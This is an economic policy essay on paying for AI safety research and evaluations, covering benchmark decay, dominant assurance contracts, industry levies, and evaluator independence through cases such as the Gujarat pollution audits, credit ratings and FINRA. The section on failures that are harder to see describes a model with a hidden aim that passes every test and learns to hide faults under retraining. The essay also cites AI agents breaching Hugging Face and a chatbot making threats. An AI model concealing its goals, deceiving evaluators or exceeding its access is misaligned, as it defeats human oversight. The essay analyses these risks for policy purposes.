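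Maintaining safety tools is cheap by the industry's standards. If the five corporate groups behind the March 2026 grants gave the same $12.5 million to safety tools every year, they could employ about 40 maintainers at $300,000 each. But grants such as those from the AI Safety Fund mostly pay for new tests, and researchers who want to publish gain more from building a new tool than from repairing an old one. A funder might therefore copy the German contracts and pay specifically for maintenance.

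Unlike code, benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, can also lose their value through use. A model that has trained on the questions may remember the answers instead of working them out. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new questions to match a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models did noticeably worse on the new questions, though the strongest did about as well as on the originals. Models can also become so good that nearly all of them score close to 100%, and the test no longer shows which are better.

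A published benchmark is therefore not quite a public good, because a developer that trains on it makes it less useful to everyone else. Keeping the questions secret keeps them useful for longer. MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes tests for AI, publishes some of the prompts in its AILuminate safety benchmark and withholds others. But outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes, and secrecy doesn't stop models from improving until the test is too easy for them.

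Suppose, again with invented figures, that a good set of questions about dangerous abilities costs $1 million to write and stays useful for two years. Keeping ten such sets current would cost $5 million a year for as long as models keep improving. A single $10 million grant would leave the field with ten outdated tests after two years. Benchmark writers have to keep replacing their work, while software maintainers can often go months without a major repair. Running the tests on a particular model is a separate expense.

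### Failures that are harder to see

After Heartbleed was disclosed, anyone could see a vulnerable server leak its memory, and the fix took only a few lines of code. Website owners installed it and replaced their keys. Donors could see what had gone wrong and what their money might prevent.

Some alignment failures would give donors no such signal. A model with a hidden aim might behave well in every test and for months of ordinary use. If the first sign were a catastrophe, there might be no chance to repair the damage. Even if researchers noticed a fault earlier, retraining might teach the model to hide it, whereas programmers can usually check that a code fix has worked.

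Security flaws can also stay hidden. Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years, and the xz backdoor nearly reached a large share of the world's servers. And many AI failures are easy to see, including the threats from Microsoft's Bing chatbot and the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Incidents like these could bring in money for alignment, much as Heartbleed did for OpenSSL.

Donors who respond to an incident tend to pay for preventing a repeat of it. OpenSSL got money for developers and an audit in 2014, after the Heartbleed bug, but eight years later Lasse Collin was still maintaining XZ Utils alone. A breach by AI agents would probably attract money for better monitoring of agents, and much less for detecting hidden aims, which have never caused a known accident. Work on hidden aims needs funders who commit money before anything goes wrong and keep paying through years without a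 visible incident.

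## Can rivals be brought to pay their share through pledges or levies?

Developers would find it easier to commit money before anything goes wrong if each knew that its rivals would pay too. A conditional pledge offers that assurance, because a company that signs one owes money only if enough others sign too. If companies won't sign, a government can impose a levy, which is a compulsory charge on every firm in an industry, used to fund a shared purpose.

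### Pledges that depend on other pledges

Economists call a set of conditional pledges an assurance contract. In an invented example, a shared safety test costs $90 million to develop and is worth $40 million to each of three developers. Each pledges $30 million on the condition that all three sign, and if they do, each gains $10 million. The condition is believable because two developers that went ahead without the third would pay $45 million each and lose $5 million.

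The contract protects a developer from paying for a project that the others abandon. But a developer that expects a rival to refuse has little reason to sign, since signing would achieve nothing and still require some legal fees and management time. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, points out that this pessimism can be self-fulfilling, with each party holding back because it expects the others to.

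Tabarrok's solution, the dominant assurance contract, adds a sponsor who pays everyone who signed a bonus if the contract fails. The table shows what one of the three developers would gain from each choice if the bonus were $2 million.

| How many of the other two sign | It refuses | It signs an assurance contract | It signs a dominant assurance contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $2 million |
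| One | $0 | $0 | $2 million |
| Both | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |

With the bonus, signing is the developer's best choice whatever the other two do. If all three see this, the project goes ahead and the sponsor pays nothing. The sponsor can lose at most $4 million, which happens if two sign and the third refuses. A charity could therefore raise $90 million from the industry by risking $4 million.

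The bonuses can't be too generous, or companies might prefer the contract to fail. In *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, Cason and Zubrickas (2017) find that in theory the project always goes ahead if the bonuses total no more than its net value, which is $30 million here.

*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) tested refund bonuses on students in groups of ten. Each student learned privately what a project was worth to them, between 20 and 100 experimental dollars, and the group had two minutes to pledge a total of 300. Every project was worth more to the group than it cost. Groups offered only a refund if the project failed funded 43.5% of projects. Adding a 20% bonus on all pledges raised this to 60.5%, and limiting the bonus to pledges made in the first minute raised it to 67.0%. The difference between the two bonus schemes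 could be due to chance, but the early bonus cost the sponsor less.

So even the best scheme failed a third of the time, although every project was worth funding. One reason was that students increasingly waited until the final seconds to see what others would do. Developers negotiating over months could also hold back in this way.

Holding out is more tempting when the project can go ahead without everyone. For the $100 million method worth $40 million to each of five developers, an organiser could ask for any four signatures, but each developer would rather be the one that doesn't pay. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar temptation, where a deal needed several owners to agree to sell and those who held out could earn more. By the second half of the sessions, bonuses had increased sales by 35% and nearly doubled how often enough owners agreed.

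### A small group of rivals

Tabarrok (2017), in *Making Markets Work Better*, quotes the philosopher David Hume's argument that a thousand people could never agree on a joint project, because each would look for an excuse to leave the expense to the rest. Three developers, by contrast, can negotiate directly, and each knows that the outcome depends on whether it signs. They also have enough at stake to work out what the project is worth to them.

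Large groups are harder for dominant assurance contracts too. Tabarrok modeled a case in which nobody knows how much the others value the good, and those values are spread evenly from zero to some maximum. A profit-seeking sponsor then does best with terms that succeed only half the time. A post on the forum LessWrong, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, argues that the contracts can't raise much money under realistic conditions, because it is hard to find many people who all value a good above some minimum.

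A sponsor can investigate three companies much more thoroughly than it could a thousand donors. But if the contract needs all three, it fails if the sponsor misjudges even one. If each developer is 80% likely to value the test at more than its $30 million share, the chance that all three do is only 51%. The sponsor would pay about $1.7 million in bonuses on average, which is still cheap for an even chance of raising $90 million.

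Secrecy makes it harder for the sponsor to guess what a solution is worth to each developer. A developer that has privately solved the problem gains nothing from a shared solution, and may not want to reveal this by refusing to sign. One that does need the solution can claim to value it little and ask to pay a smaller share. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) quotes Samuelson's warning that people have a selfish interest in giving "false signals" about what a public good is worth to them. A bonus rewards a developer for signing, but it doesn't help the sponsor set the price.

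Rivalry can also lower a project's true value to a developer. Suppose the test is worth $40 million to the leading developer, but would also help the other two win $15 million of its business. The project is then worth only $25 million to the leader, so it won't pay $30 million even after the other two have signed. The students in the laboratory didn't face this problem, because helping another member of the group did not hurt them after the game. The experiments are therefore better evidence that bonuses reduce the fear of paying alone than that bonuses would make competitors cooperate.

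Assurance contracts also need a project of a definite size. Tabarrok limited his analysis to goods such as bridges and lighthouses, where an outsider can estimate how much to build. A fixed bank of test questions fits this requirement well. Open-ended alignment research is a weaker fit, though developers could sign up for, say, a three-year programme with a set budget.

### A fund for checking AI mathematics

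OpenAI and Anthropic have already jointly paid for something neither could keep to itself. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. It withdrew three the next day because of an error with a plus or minus sign. 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with material a computer could use to check the reasoning. People would have to read and explain the rest.

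Some mathematicians resented the extra work. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," the Association for Human Mathematics said, according to Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026). Nine days after the manuscripts came out, the Simons Foundation (2026), a charity that funds mathematics and science, announced a $15 million effort with the two companies to help mathematicians deal with AI.

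OpenAI pledged $5 million. 凤凰网 puts Anthropic's contribution of money, computing power and access to its Claude models at $5 million as well, which would leave about $5 million for the foundation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that the foundation will choose among proposals for workshops, conferences and other activities, and that one aim is to develop standards for reviewing AI-assisted results.

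The companies announced their contributions together, so neither had to go first, and a respected charity handles the money. Checking published proofs also doesn't reveal how either company trains its models. The same arrangement could work for alignment theory, where researchers publish proofs that others need to check and explain, but it would be much harder to use for tests of unreleased models.

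But we can't infer much from the case about whether rivals would share a large bill. OpenAI had critics to win over, and might have paid its $5 million without Anthropic. The fund also followed a public embarrassment, as the money for OpenSSL followed Heartbleed.

### Romer's industry boards

Once companies have agreed that shared research is worth paying for, a levy can stop any of them from backing out. Romer (1993), in *Implementing a National Technology Strategy with Self-Organizing Industry Investment Boards*, proposed letting American industries vote such a charge on themselves. Paul Romer, who later won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on growth, laid out the procedure:

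1. Companies ask the commerce secretary for a levy and explain what shared need it would meet.
2. The secretary holds a hearing to check that the need is real.
3. Every firm in the industry votes, with votes counted by sales, by number of firms or by both.
4. If a large enough majority agrees, every firm has to pay, for example 1% of its sales. The law would cap the rate at around 2%.
5. Each firm decides which of several research boards receives its money, and can start a new board if it dislikes the existing ones.
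6. The industry votes again from time to time and can end the levy.

The government would enforce payment but never receive the money. The boards could fund only work that benefits the whole industry, and would have to make it public. They could not pay for lobbying or return money to the firms.

Romer modelled this proposal on farming. Under a 1937 law, American growers of a crop can impose a compulsory charge by vote, typically if two thirds of them agree or if those in favour produce two thirds of the output. Romer added the competing boards to keep any one board from becoming complacent.

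Zvi Griliches, who discussed the proposal when Romer presented it, worried that firms might not vote for the levy if competition would pass the gains on to their customers, a problem that research consortia also face. He also worried that a small firm could send its money to a pet project and rely on larger firms to fund the important research, which would bring back free riding. Free riding of this kind should be a milder problem with five large AI developers, although each might still set up a board to fund whatever its own engineers wanted.

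A vote on a levy can stop developers from free-riding on each other, but it doesn't make them account for benefits to the public. If the $100 million method is worth only $15 million to each of five developers, all five would vote against paying $20 million each for it, even if its value to the public justified the cost. To fund it, a government would have to impose the levy without the industry's consent or add money of its own.

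### Farm levies in Australia

Australian farmers pay levies on what they sell, and a research corporation for each industry spends the proceeds. The government matches what each corporation spends on research, up to 0.5% of the value of its industry's output. Most grain growers pay 0.99% of the value of their crop for research. Wool growers, whose levy also pays for marketing, vote on the rate every three years, and in 2018 they cut it from 2% to 1.5%.

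The research seems to have returned more than it cost. In 2010 an evaluation for the corporations' joint council estimated that a random sample of projects would return about $10.50 over 25 years for each dollar spent. The council had an interest in a high figure, and such estimates depend on guesses about what farmers would have done without the research.

A high return also raises the question of why taxpayers should contribute. In 2011 the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government, concluded that farmers would have had good reason to pay for much of the research themselves. It recommended halving the limit on the government's matching contributions, but the government left the limit unchanged. By the same reasoning, a levy on AI developers could pay for research they need, with public money saved for research that mainly protects outsiders.

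### What happened when utilities began to compete

American electricity companies set up the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in 1972, after senators proposed a federal research agency paid for by a tax on electricity. Membership was voluntary but cost companies little, because each was a monopoly in its own area and state regulators let it recover its research spending from customers.

That changed in the 1990s, when governments began opening the market to competition. GAO's *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998) reports that members' contributions to EPRI fell from $424 million in 1994 to $300 million in 1996. Of the 80 utilities that GAO contacted, 12 left, and most of the others stayed but paid less. Many utilities also switched from long-term joint projects to private ones with a quick payoff. The economist Linda Cohen said in the discussion of Romer's proposal that Southern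 California Edison, one of the largest and most innovative utilities, had already left because it no longer wanted to share its technology.

The utilities' research managers told GAO that they cut research mainly to prepare for competition, though Congress was also cutting federal energy research at the time. *Research Support for the Power Industry*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the electric and gas industry cut its basic research by two thirds between 1995 and 1996.

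The gas industry had a compulsory charge for research, but pipelines could sometimes reduce or avoid it. The federal energy regulator, FERC, approved a surcharge on gas that moved through interstate pipelines, and the money went to the Gas Research Institute. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *WATCHING WASHINGTON FUNDING FOR GAS RESEARCH*, about 1.5 cents per thousand cubic feet was enough for a $200 million annual budget. Consumers were supposed to pay the surcharge, but when pipelines had to cut their prices to keep customers, their shareholders paid it instead. FERC let one pipeline drop the surcharge to meet competition, and another soon asked to do the same. Pipelines that discounted their rates could also pay the institute less.

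FERC's *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding* (1997) proposed to fix this by funding research with wide benefits through a surcharge that no pipeline could discount or avoid. The industry chose to end compulsory payments instead. Under a 1998 settlement, the existing surcharge shrank each year and ended in 2004. That year the institute's successor asked for a new one to raise $48 million a year. Lorenzetti reports in *GTI debates* (2004) that gas utilities and the Department of Transportation supported the request, while gas producers and industrial customers opposed it. FERC rejected it in *Order on Application for Advance Approval of a Research and Development Program* (2004) because the 1998 settlement had promised an end to compulsory funding.

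AI developers already face the kind of strong competition that drove utilities out of EPRI. Cohen argued that in competitive markets, forcing every firm to take part may be the only way to sustain joint research. But EPRI still collected $300 million in voluntary funding in 1996 alone, about 30 times what the AI Safety Fund started with.

### A levy on AI developers

The best-known recent proposals to charge AI companies are meant to help workers, not to fund safety research. In May 2025 Amodei suggested a "token tax" to Axios, under which perhaps 3% of the revenue from using AI models would go to the government for redistribution. Later that year the American senator Mark Kelly proposed that AI companies pay into a fund for retraining and infrastructure.

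Britain's gambling levy is a closer model for safety research because it makes an industry pay to study and reduce the harm it causes. Companies used to choose how much to give, and some gave as little as £1. Since April 2025 they have had to pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep from customers' bets, depending on the type of business. A fifth of the money goes to research, and the rest to prevention and treatment.

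For AI, even a low rate would raise a lot. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) gives the figure for OpenAI. At 0.5%:

0.005 × ($17 billion + $10 billion) = $135 million a quarter

For one quarter, Anthropic would pay $85 million and OpenAI would pay $50 million, ten times its pledge to the mathematics fund. Over a year the two companies would pay $540 million, about as much as the main charitable funders gave to AI safety in 2025. Google and others would add to that.

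Some of the research funded by the levy would replace research that developers already fund, because they could cut their own safety budgets to pay it. Anthropic would owe $340 million a year, more than the roughly $250 million it may have spent on computing for safety research in 2025. A government could let companies deduct the cost of the safety research they publish, but it would have to decide what counts as safety research, as it would with a tax credit.

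### What to charge

Revenue is the easiest base to check, because companies already report it and auditors examine it, but it is less clear how much of a company's revenue comes from AI. Google can include an AI model in a search engine or an office subscription, and Meta can give one away to keep people on its social networks. A developer that sells through a cloud company may also be able to choose whether to record the customer's whole payment or only its own share. The law would need one rule for all developers. Companies that are losing money, such as OpenAI, would also have to pay a charge on revenue.

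A charge on computing power would apply to companies that give their models away. At a rate of 0.5%, OpenAI would owe $250 million on the $50 billion it is expected to spend on computing in 2026. The same rate applied to a year's revenue, at the third-quarter pace, would come to $200 million. The government could collect the charge from cloud companies and chip sellers. Romer suggested a similar charge on semiconductors, at 20 cents per million transistors, for both imported and American chips.

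Developers could avoid a charge on computing by training models abroad or renting chips through companies that don't report to the government. If the charge applied only above a certain amount of computing, they could split a project among several subsidiaries. The charge would also make safety experiments more expensive unless the government exempted them, and an exemption would give developers a reason to describe other experiments as safety work.

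Research spending is the weakest of the three bases for a levy. Companies decide for themselves where research ends and product development begins, and a levy would encourage them to label less of their work as research, whereas China's tax cut led them to label more of it that way. A levy would also discourage all research, including safety research.

A levy on revenue therefore seems the best place to start, with a charge on computing for large developers that earn little from their models. Few companies would move a data centre to escape a charge of 0.5%, but some might at 5%.

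### Who spends the money

If developers chose the projects, as on Romer's boards, the research would probably be useful to them, but it might consist mostly of work they would have done anyway. A government agency could fund research on risks to outsiders, but it might know less about the problems inside the newest models. It might also divert the money to other purposes in a tight budget year. Romer's plan kept the money out of the government's hands because he worried about this kind of political interference.

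One solution is to let developers direct half of the $135 million to boards of their choice, for problems they all share, and have an independent grant maker spend the other half on research that mainly protects the public. Each half would be about $68 million a quarter, nearly twice the Alignment Project's whole budget. Even that might be too much at first, because the field has few experienced supervisors. The grant maker would need permission to save money from one year to the next, or it would have to fund weak projects to use up its budget.

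### Foreign developers and free models

Romer would have charged the levy where goods are sold. Foreign firms would pay on their American sales and get the same vote as American firms, while American firms would pay nothing on exports. For AI, this would stop a developer from escaping the levy by moving its headquarters. But if half of Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales were abroad, an American levy would raise $67.5 million a quarter instead of $135 million, unless other countries adopted one too.

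Foreign governments could also undermine equal treatment. The economist Michael Katz warned in the discussion of Romer's plan that a country could levy a charge on everyone and then quietly refund its own firms through subsidies. A government could easily do this to promote its national AI developer.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to levy. A Chinese developer such as DeepSeek may earn nothing when an American company runs the developer's model on its own machines. The levy could apply to cloud companies that sell access to the model, much as Romer would have let either the maker or the buyer of an imported chip pay. Users who run a model privately would still pay nothing. That lost revenue may be tolerable, since safety researchers rely on these models too.

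### Would a levy protect the largest companies?

Romer thought the biggest risk in his plan was that established firms would use it against new competitors. His example was a steelworkers' union that wanted a $5 charge on every ton of steel to cover the pension and health costs of large, older steelmakers. Newer, cheaper mills would have paid for their rivals' obligations. His main safeguard was to let firms unhappy with a board send their money to another.

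An AI levy could favour large developers in less obvious ways. A flat fee would hurt small companies most, as Sematech's minimum dues did. Large developers might also vote for a high rate because they could afford it more easily, or steer the money to safety methods that work only with enormous computing power. Weighting votes by revenue would make this easier, since Anthropic and OpenAI could outvote dozens of smaller companies.

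A levy on a percentage of revenue, with an exemption for small companies, would avoid much of this. If each company paid nothing on its first $500 million of revenue in a quarter, Anthropic and OpenAI would still pay $130 million between them, and most start-ups would owe nothing. New companies could even gain from the levy, because they could use the published tests and methods instead of developing their own.

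## Who should pay for evaluations, and can the evaluators stay independent?

A levy could pay for evaluations as well as research, but whoever pays for an evaluation may have a stake in the result. Writing a test and running it on a particular company's model are separate jobs, and funding each one causes a different problem.

Suppose a test of whether a model could sabotage a power grid costs $2 million to write and $50,000 to run. Five developers each release four models a year, so evaluators run the test 20 times a year. (These figures are invented.) The evaluator that wrote the test would have to charge $150,000 a run to recover its costs within a year. If it publishes the test so that outsiders can check it, a competitor can offer it for little more than $50,000 a run. Arrow's argument about research therefore applies to writing tests, and the people who write them mostly depend on grants.

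The shortage matters because tests go out of date. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them.

Developers have a reason to pay for evaluations, since they may need to show businesses or regulators that their models are safe. But a developer loses sales for every week that a bad result delays a release, and it can hire a different evaluator next time. An evaluator that wants to keep the work can make a bad result less likely without lying. It can give the model fewer attempts at each task, or weaker tools, and truthfully report that the model failed the tasks.

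### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state required plants likely to pollute heavily to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution and reported it to the state regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants. They left about half of the plants under the old rules and moved the others, chosen at random, to a new system with four parts:

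1. Each plant got an auditor at random instead of choosing one.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
3. Independent technicians revisited some of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the technicians.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the technicians found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The difference remained when the economists compared the same auditing firms under both sets of rules, so it didn't come only from more honest firms joining the new system.

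The plants in the new system also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. The reduction was modest, but most of it came from the worst polluters. The regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Still, random assignment would reduce an evaluator's financial incentive to go easy on a developer. Suppose an evaluator earns a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. A harsh report could cost it $5 million. If someone other than the developer assigns the work at random, the report has no effect on who hires the evaluator next year.

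Rechecking an AI evaluation would be harder than rechecking a chimney's emissions. A technician can return to the chimney with the same instrument, but a model's score depends on its version, its tools and how hard the testers tried to get good performance from it. A second team would need the same access as the first, or at least complete records of what the model did. Few organisations can test frontier models well. If only three qualified, random assignment would give a developer the same evaluator again a third of the time. Evaluators might also hope to work for that developer later.

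The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could penalize plants or even close them. Making reports on AI models more honest would achieve less if nobody could act on them.

### Who pays for a credit rating

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Until the early 1970s, investors paid for the ratings. The agencies then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, which created a conflict of interest. One common explanation for the change is that photocopiers made it easy for investors to pass ratings on to others who hadn't paid. Free riding may therefore have helped create the conflict, and AI developers could similarly end up paying for tests of their own models if nobody else does.

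The agencies didn't all switch at the same time, which let the economists John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compare them. Moody's started charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's in 1974. Between those years, Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its ratings rose, which eliminated the difference.

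The danger became obvious in the 2008 financial crisis. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official American inquiry. The conflict of interest wasn't the only cause, since the agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

In 2010, after the financial crisis, the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to new securities of this kind, much as the Gujarat experiment assigned auditors. The final law required a study instead, and the financial regulator never introduced the system, so companies could still choose who rated their securities.

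### An institute with two paymasters

The Health Effects Institute, which studies how air pollution affects health, takes money from industry without letting companies choose the researchers. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and carmakers set it up in 1980, and each side pays half of its core budget. An independent board governs the institute. One committee of scientists selects the studies, and a different committee reviews the results. The institute publishes the results whichever side they help, and doesn't recommend policies.

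Its best-known case began with a 1993 Harvard study of six American cities, which found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied partly on this work when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups demanded the data, but Harvard had promised to keep the participants' medical information confidential, so it agreed to let the institute arrange a reanalysis instead.

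The institute chose a team that had no part in the original study, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. In 2000 the team reported that it had reproduced the main results and that they held up under many other analyses. The EPA and the carmakers largely accepted these findings, although some politicians who opposed the limits demanded the data again in 2013.

AI developers also hold information that they can't publish, such as the inner workings of a model or instructions for making a pathogen. An institute that both developers and the government trusted could examine it for them. It helps if developers and the government pay equal shares, because each would object if the other gained control. But the Health Effects Institute mostly funds research that takes years, and it doesn't decide whether a particular car may go on sale, so it is a better model for an institute that writes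 tests than for one that runs them before a release.

### Brokers who pay for their own regulator

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI that would do both jobs. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Deutscher (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, describes FINRA as a nonprofit funded by the companies it regulates and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

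Developers would submit their models 30 days before general release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first and could become compulsory once the tests had proved reliable. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, adds that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous.

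Hassabis wants the standards body's tests refreshed every quarter, so writing them would be a permanent expense. He expects industry to provide most of the money, because the body would have to attract excellent researchers and pay for large-scale testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Developers would also supply most of the computing power and technical staff. Independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board.

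Unlike a rating agency, FINRA doesn't risk losing a customer when it writes a harsh report. An American brokerage that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA and pay its fees, and can't move to a more lenient competitor. In this respect FINRA is closer to the central pool in Gujarat, and its fees work like a levy.

That doesn't guarantee good supervision. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's own board found that FINRA had received credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford, who ran a fraud worth billions of dollars, but had missed chances to investigate him.

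### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have taken up Hassabis's idea, but without the government supervision. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that they hoped to launch their own body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese summary of the same reporting, the White House drafted an executive order but stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

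The Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. In September its enforcement powers were still undefined (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The working group was still debating whether the Authority should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

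Whether the Authority can avoid the conflict of interest will largely depend on that choice. If it only certifies auditors, and each developer then hires one from the list, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's old rules. Certification would exclude incompetent auditors, but the competent ones would still need developers to hire them. If the Authority collected the fees and assigned the auditors, the arrangement would have the most important parts of Gujarat's reformed system.

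Voluntary membership is another weakness. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and none can leave and stay in business as a broker. If three developers each pay a third of the Authority's budget, any one of them can quit after a bad result and cut the budget by a third. The Authority could reduce this risk by collecting several years' fees in advance.

### Who would control it?

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares developers that fund their own evaluators to bond issuers that pay for their own ratings. Its three writers include former chief AI officials from the National Security Agency and the government's standards institute. When they published their criticism in July, the proposed body still had a government supervisor. Most of their criticism applies more strongly to the version without one.

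The writers note that FINRA protects its independence by giving public representatives more board seats than the industry has. But the balance can change even if the number of seats doesn't, if those representatives develop conflicts of interest. The writers call this "composition drift". It would be a particular danger in AI, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, hold shares in one or might want a job there.

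Their remedy is to fund three functions separately. Only neutral funders would pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through the benchmark consortium MLCommons. Evaluation itself would have its own finances. They think a better design can deal with the conflicts, so they see no reason to delay.

Smaller companies worry instead about their largest competitors' influence over the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but objected to the leading companies writing them. Some of The Information's sources also feared that the Authority would become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open-weight models.

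According to 李, the first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many open-weight developers, and would cover them later only if their models became capable enough. That would spare smaller companies the cost of testing, but it could also mean that three rivals write the rules before the others join. Hassabis's plan to put open-source representatives on the board addresses that problem more directly, if those representatives have real votes.

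Industry funding remains tempting because developers have plenty of money and the computing power that large tests require. A badly funded public evaluator that used old tests could be less useful than a well-funded industry body with some bias. But an evaluator can use a developer's computing power without letting the developer choose the pass mark.

### Hiring an auditor by 31 December

While the Authority was still being planned, six companies agreed to outside audits. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed on 29 September, binds the chipmaker Nvidia as well as five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

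- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them too
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company has since agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim for the board committee to have met by then. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist, and they have no deadline for finishing an audit.

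The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start. The libertarian Cato Institute was fairly positive, and *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the accord a step forward for self-regulation in many ways, but says it leaves questions open.

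One of those questions is who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them. It could also agree to examine only a few risks, and customers might mistake its favourable report for approval of the whole system. The accord does leave this gap, though Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who can provide it.

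Even with perfect rules on auditors' qualifications, the developer would still choose and pay the auditor. And because the accord asks auditors to assess a company's own controls, it gives nobody a reason to pay for a new test that every company could use.

### Evaluators who refuse company money

The nonprofit METR avoids the conflict of interest by taking no money from AI companies. It raised about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which brings together large charitable donors. Charitable money suits writing tests because donors want other people to use the results and have no model to sell. For example, the whole field now uses METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete.

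But a company can influence an evaluator without paying it. The Council on Foreign Relations writers say developers grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing report might not get access to the next model. Charities are also unlikely to pay for routine tests of every release, and may not want to subsidise profitable companies.

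Government institutes have a stronger claim to independence. Britain's AI Security Institute, which writes and runs tests, grew out of a taskforce that began in 2023 with £100 million of public money. Governments can also see secret intelligence about threats, which helps them design tests for weapons risks, and they would be well placed to keep results that are too dangerous to publish.

But governments have their own interests. A minister who wants to attract AI investment may not welcome a damaging report on a large investor. Public salaries also make it hard for government institutes to compete with developers for staff, and a new government can change an institute's priorities. Where developers give access to their models voluntarily, a government institute depends on their goodwill, much as METR does.

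### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has offered outsiders much deeper access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) commits the company to hosting evaluators from an outside group, such as METR, with ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He wants governments to require the same of other frontier developers.

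Ongoing access makes it harder for a company to show evaluators only what it wants them to see. It could also improve the tests, since people who watch a model go wrong during training will know what to test for. The field would benefit only if the evaluators' agreement with the company let them publish what they learned. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. That depends in large part on terms such as the right to publish.

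Amodei's precedent is the supervisors who work inside banks, whose record is mixed. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why it had missed the risks that led to the financial crisis. He found that its supervisors deferred too much to the banks, and one employee told him of seeing this "capture" set in within three weeks. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would help, though developers would worry about evaluators taking their secrets to other companies.

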